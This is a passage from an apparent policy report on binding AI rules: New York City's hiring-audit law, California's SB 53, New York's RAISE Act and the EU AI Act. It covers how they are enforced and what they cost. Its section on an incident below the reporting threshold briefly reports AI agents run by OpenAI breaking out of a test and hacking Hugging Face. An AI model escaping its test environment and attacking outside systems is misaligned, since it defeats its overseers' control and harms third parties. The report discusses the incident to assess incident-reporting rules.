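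If companies made fewer promises, the main harm would be losing the ones they would have kept. Customers are better off without some promises, such as a claim of zero bias that nobody had tested. The FTC order against IntelliVision stops the company from misrepresenting how its software performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones.

Legislators can reduce that cost by making some statements compulsory. Websites could once avoid most deception claims about privacy by promising nothing. In 2003 California passed a law requiring commercial sites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy, and a site that broke its policy could then face a claim. But companies could still make vague promises. A law on hiring software could avoid this by requiring vendors to publish how often their products reject qualified applicants in each age group. Employers could compare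 those figures before buying, and the FTC could check them much more easily than a claim to be aligned with the AI RMF.

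## The record of mandatory AI rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures on how hiring software treats applicants of different races and sexes, though the figures don't cover age. The law took effect in July 2023, so it is one of the few binding AI rules old enough for researchers to have studied. Newer laws in California and the European Union cover the developers of the most capable models. People who think standards need legal backing would expect such rules to change how companies behave and give the public better grounds for trust.

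### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain software to choose people for jobs or promotions. Each year, such an employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the software.

The auditor calculates each group's "impact ratio" by dividing the share of the group that the software selects by the share it selects from the most successful group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it,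 though the employer might then face a discrimination claim.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether applicants could find this information. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for it as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each employer.

| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
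| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both. Some others may have sent notices to applicants, but the students did not apply for jobs. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

### Why a missing audit proves little

The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives the software's score 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and references 20% therefore needs an audit. Another company could buy the same product, give the score and the interview 40% each and references 20%, and not need one. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their use, and applicants can't see the weights.

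An employer that has posted nothing may have no such software, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply with the law but not those that break it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The gap makes widespread avoidance plausible but doesn't prove it, because the law may not cover much of that software.

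The law did change some employers' conduct. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits, most of which would probably not be public without the law. One employer told Wright's team that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. Whether that helped applicants depends on how biased its human recruiters are, and the law does not require figures on them.

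### What the published audits leave out

Of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues examined, only nine were below 0.8. The software may be mostly fair, but employers also have good reason to hide bad results. The fine for one violation can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 is evidence for a discrimination case that could cost much more. In a related study, auditors said many tools, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and some clients had paid for audits they did not post. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, but the researchers could not establish why.

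Mandatory labels should stop companies from hiding low grades, but an employer can still hide a bad audit if it can argue that its software falls outside Local Law 144.

Even an honest audit can mislead, because the auditor of software that scores applicants counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median. The audit would report the women's rate divided by the men's, which is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 30 applicants, and they are 20 men and 10 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.5, which the audit would not show.

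Missing data cause a similar problem. Suppose software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, and rejects another 40 people who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues show that many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 once missing data are taken into account.

The audits gave applicants little basis for trust. The students often failed to find an audit or notice, even after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Some news outlets told readers that companies now had to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. Readers who believed this had more confidence in the software than the law justified. The rejected accountant would learn nothing about age bias from an audit, because auditors don't have to look for it.

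### Enforcement in New York City

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the law's first two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

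The department did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. Alalawi and colleagues' model predicts this kind of failure where regulators gain nothing by enforcing a rule, but inexperience with a new subject could also explain it. Complaints are unlikely to prompt much enforcement anyway, because few applicants know enough about an employer's software to make one.

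Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, in some cases, demonstrations of the tools. It also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects tougher investigations and names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's early priorities. But no fine under Local Law 144 is publicly known. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which the bias audits can't show.

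### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

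The law requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks and prescribes no particular standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law does not cover everyday failures, such as an X-ray tool missing a cancer.

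SB 53 gives voluntary standards a small legal role. The text passed by the California Legislature requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A company can still ignore the AI RMF, but it would break the law if it made a materially false statement about following its own framework. It can also weaken that framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

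*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this design as a way to ease the dilemma of legislating too early or too late. Companies develop their own safety practices but must disclose evidence that government can check, and later laws could draw on that evidence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a co-author, co-led the state-commissioned report that first outlined the approach and has since joined Anthropic.

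Critics doubt the "verify" half. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects. The law now mainly covers employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a breach would have less protection. In the signalling model, both weaknesses lower q, the chance of catching a false claim.

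The state receives information that the public doesn't. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Starting in 2027, the office will report on incidents each year to the governor and the California Legislature, leaving out trade secrets and details that could endanger security. There is no official count of incidents yet.

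No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026. This could mean that companies are complying or that nobody has detected violations. Published frameworks don't show which, because most leading developers had published one before the law took effect.

### An incident below the threshold

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

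The threshold for reporting an incident is high. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident: death or injury caused by tampering with or stealing a model's weights, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or less if someone is in imminent danger. The Institute for Law & AI is less certain than the official and considers it unclear whether the attack was reportable under SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois.

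State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the veto a mistake. The attack is good evidence for a lower reporting threshold, but it doesn't show that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. A lower threshold would also bring in more trivial reports, and Singer and colleagues say that sorting through them is one of the state's main tasks.

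OpenAI and outside investigators published the details of the attack anyway, which supporters of voluntary standards can fairly count as a success. But the Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach for months, and a legal duty to report matters most for incidents that a company would rather not discuss.

California would also find it hard to correct the definition quickly. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general update certain definitions by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. In the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

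### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so there is no compliance record yet.

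### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how they built and tested a model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give information to businesses that build products on the model. A vendor that built its X-ray tool on such a model would therefore have a legal basis for getting details that NIST warns developers may not share.

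Developers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

These duties are broad, so the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. More than two dozen signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act and show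 its compliance in some other way.

Signing the code means more than signing the White House commitments did, because a company that refuses to sign still has a binding duty. But the code may improve companies' conduct without informing the public. Developers of models with systemic risk send their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. For example, Mistral had published no framework by June 2026, but outsiders can't tell from this whether it has given one to the AI Office.

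Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, take a model off the market and impose fines. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek or impose penalties | California attorney general | New York attorney general | European Commission |
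| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Publicly known penalties by early December 2026 | None | Not yet possible | None |

For a large company, the maximum fine for a violation is much higher in the EU than in California. Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion could save $5 million by skipping a safety test. A $1 million fine in California would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught, though the state could combine several violations and the company might also lose customers. An EU fine could reach $300 million, so a 2% chance of paying it would be enough to deter the company. However, the EU has been enforcing its rules for only four months, which is too short a time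 to show whether the threat of larger fines has changed how companies test their models.

### The postponed duties

The Act's duties for high-risk systems would matter more to the accountant and the hospital's patients. These duties include risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and an appropriate level of accuracy. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

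Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The first European standard for the Act appeared in July 2026, according to Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States. The standard covers quality management, and the Commission has yet to recognise it.

The delay spares companies from complying before they know the details. It also rewards those that did not prepare, since a vendor that spent money on bias tests for the August 2026 deadline gained no legal advantage over one that waited. If companies expect more postponements, they will have less reason to take the next deadline seriously.

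### The costs of binding rules

Business groups mostly object to the burden of complying. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) makes this case for the US Chamber of Commerce against ten bills before New York City's council. The Chamber argues that broad definitions of terms like "chatbot" could cover routine business software, that companies can't estimate costs before the city has written the detailed rules, and that overlapping penalties would invite lawsuits. It adds that most small businesses in New York worry about a patchwork of state laws. These concerns are reasonable, but the testimony reports that businesses are worried without measuring what compliance would cost them.

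In its 2021 assessment of the proposed AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, or about 4% of the system's value. Checking that the system conformed would cost a further €3,000–7,500. Companies without a quality-management system would pay much more. These figures were forecasts for a draft law, and nobody can measure the true cost until the duties apply.

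Small companies will probably find compliance hardest, because an audit can cost them almost as much as it costs a large competitor. Bologa expects many companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, and thinks small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. Only part of that expense comes from the law, because ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that its main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, most of which already had a safety framework. This argument is weaker for hiring laws, which also apply to small employers. Clearer hiring rules might reduce costs for everyone. Like the Chamber, Wright and colleagues dislike vague definitions, but they want the opposite remedy, a law covering any system that scores or ranks applicants.

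A second drawback is that Europeans may have to wait longer for useful products. In 2024, Apple held back AI features from the EU, and Meta delayed its AI assistant there. But Apple cited a competition law and Meta had run into data-protection regulators, so these cases show that regulation can delay AI products, but not that the AI Act has. A delay can also be worthwhile, for example if a hospital waits until the tool has been tested on portable X-ray machines before using it on patients.

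The laws are also slow to take effect. New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the city postponed it twice before it took effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules on hiring software will apply more than six and a half years after that.

Critics also say that rules become outdated quickly. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that "rigid, prescriptive regimes like the EU AI Act" struggle to keep pace with the technology. His company has an interest in the matter because it competes under those rules, but the Act's history supports him. The Commission wrote its proposal before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add the chapter on general-purpose models later. A light rule can become outdated just as quickly, because the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold in the law's first year.

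Supporters answer that legislators can put lasting duties in the statute and leave technical details to codes and standards, which experts can revise more easily. The EU did this, and the standards it relied on were late. California wrote fewer requirements and avoided that delay, but its law gives companies much more room to decide what safety means. Voluntary documents, including the AI RMF, also become outdated.

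### Whether trust rose after a law took effect

No known study finds that public trust in AI rose because an AI law took effect. The Melbourne survey can't show whether laws have this effect, because its interviews ended in January 2025, before any duty under the EU AI Act applied and almost a year before SB 53 took effect.

Researchers could test the effect by asking job seekers in New York City and nearby Newark, New Jersey, how much they trust hiring software, before and after a period of stricter enforcement. If trust rose more in New York City, the law would be a plausible cause. Researchers would also have to ask whether people had heard of the law, and compare reported trust with the software's impact ratios, since a general rise in trust would include trust in biased tools.

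The EU's postponement also gives researchers time to record how much patients and job applicants trust high-risk systems before the duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028.
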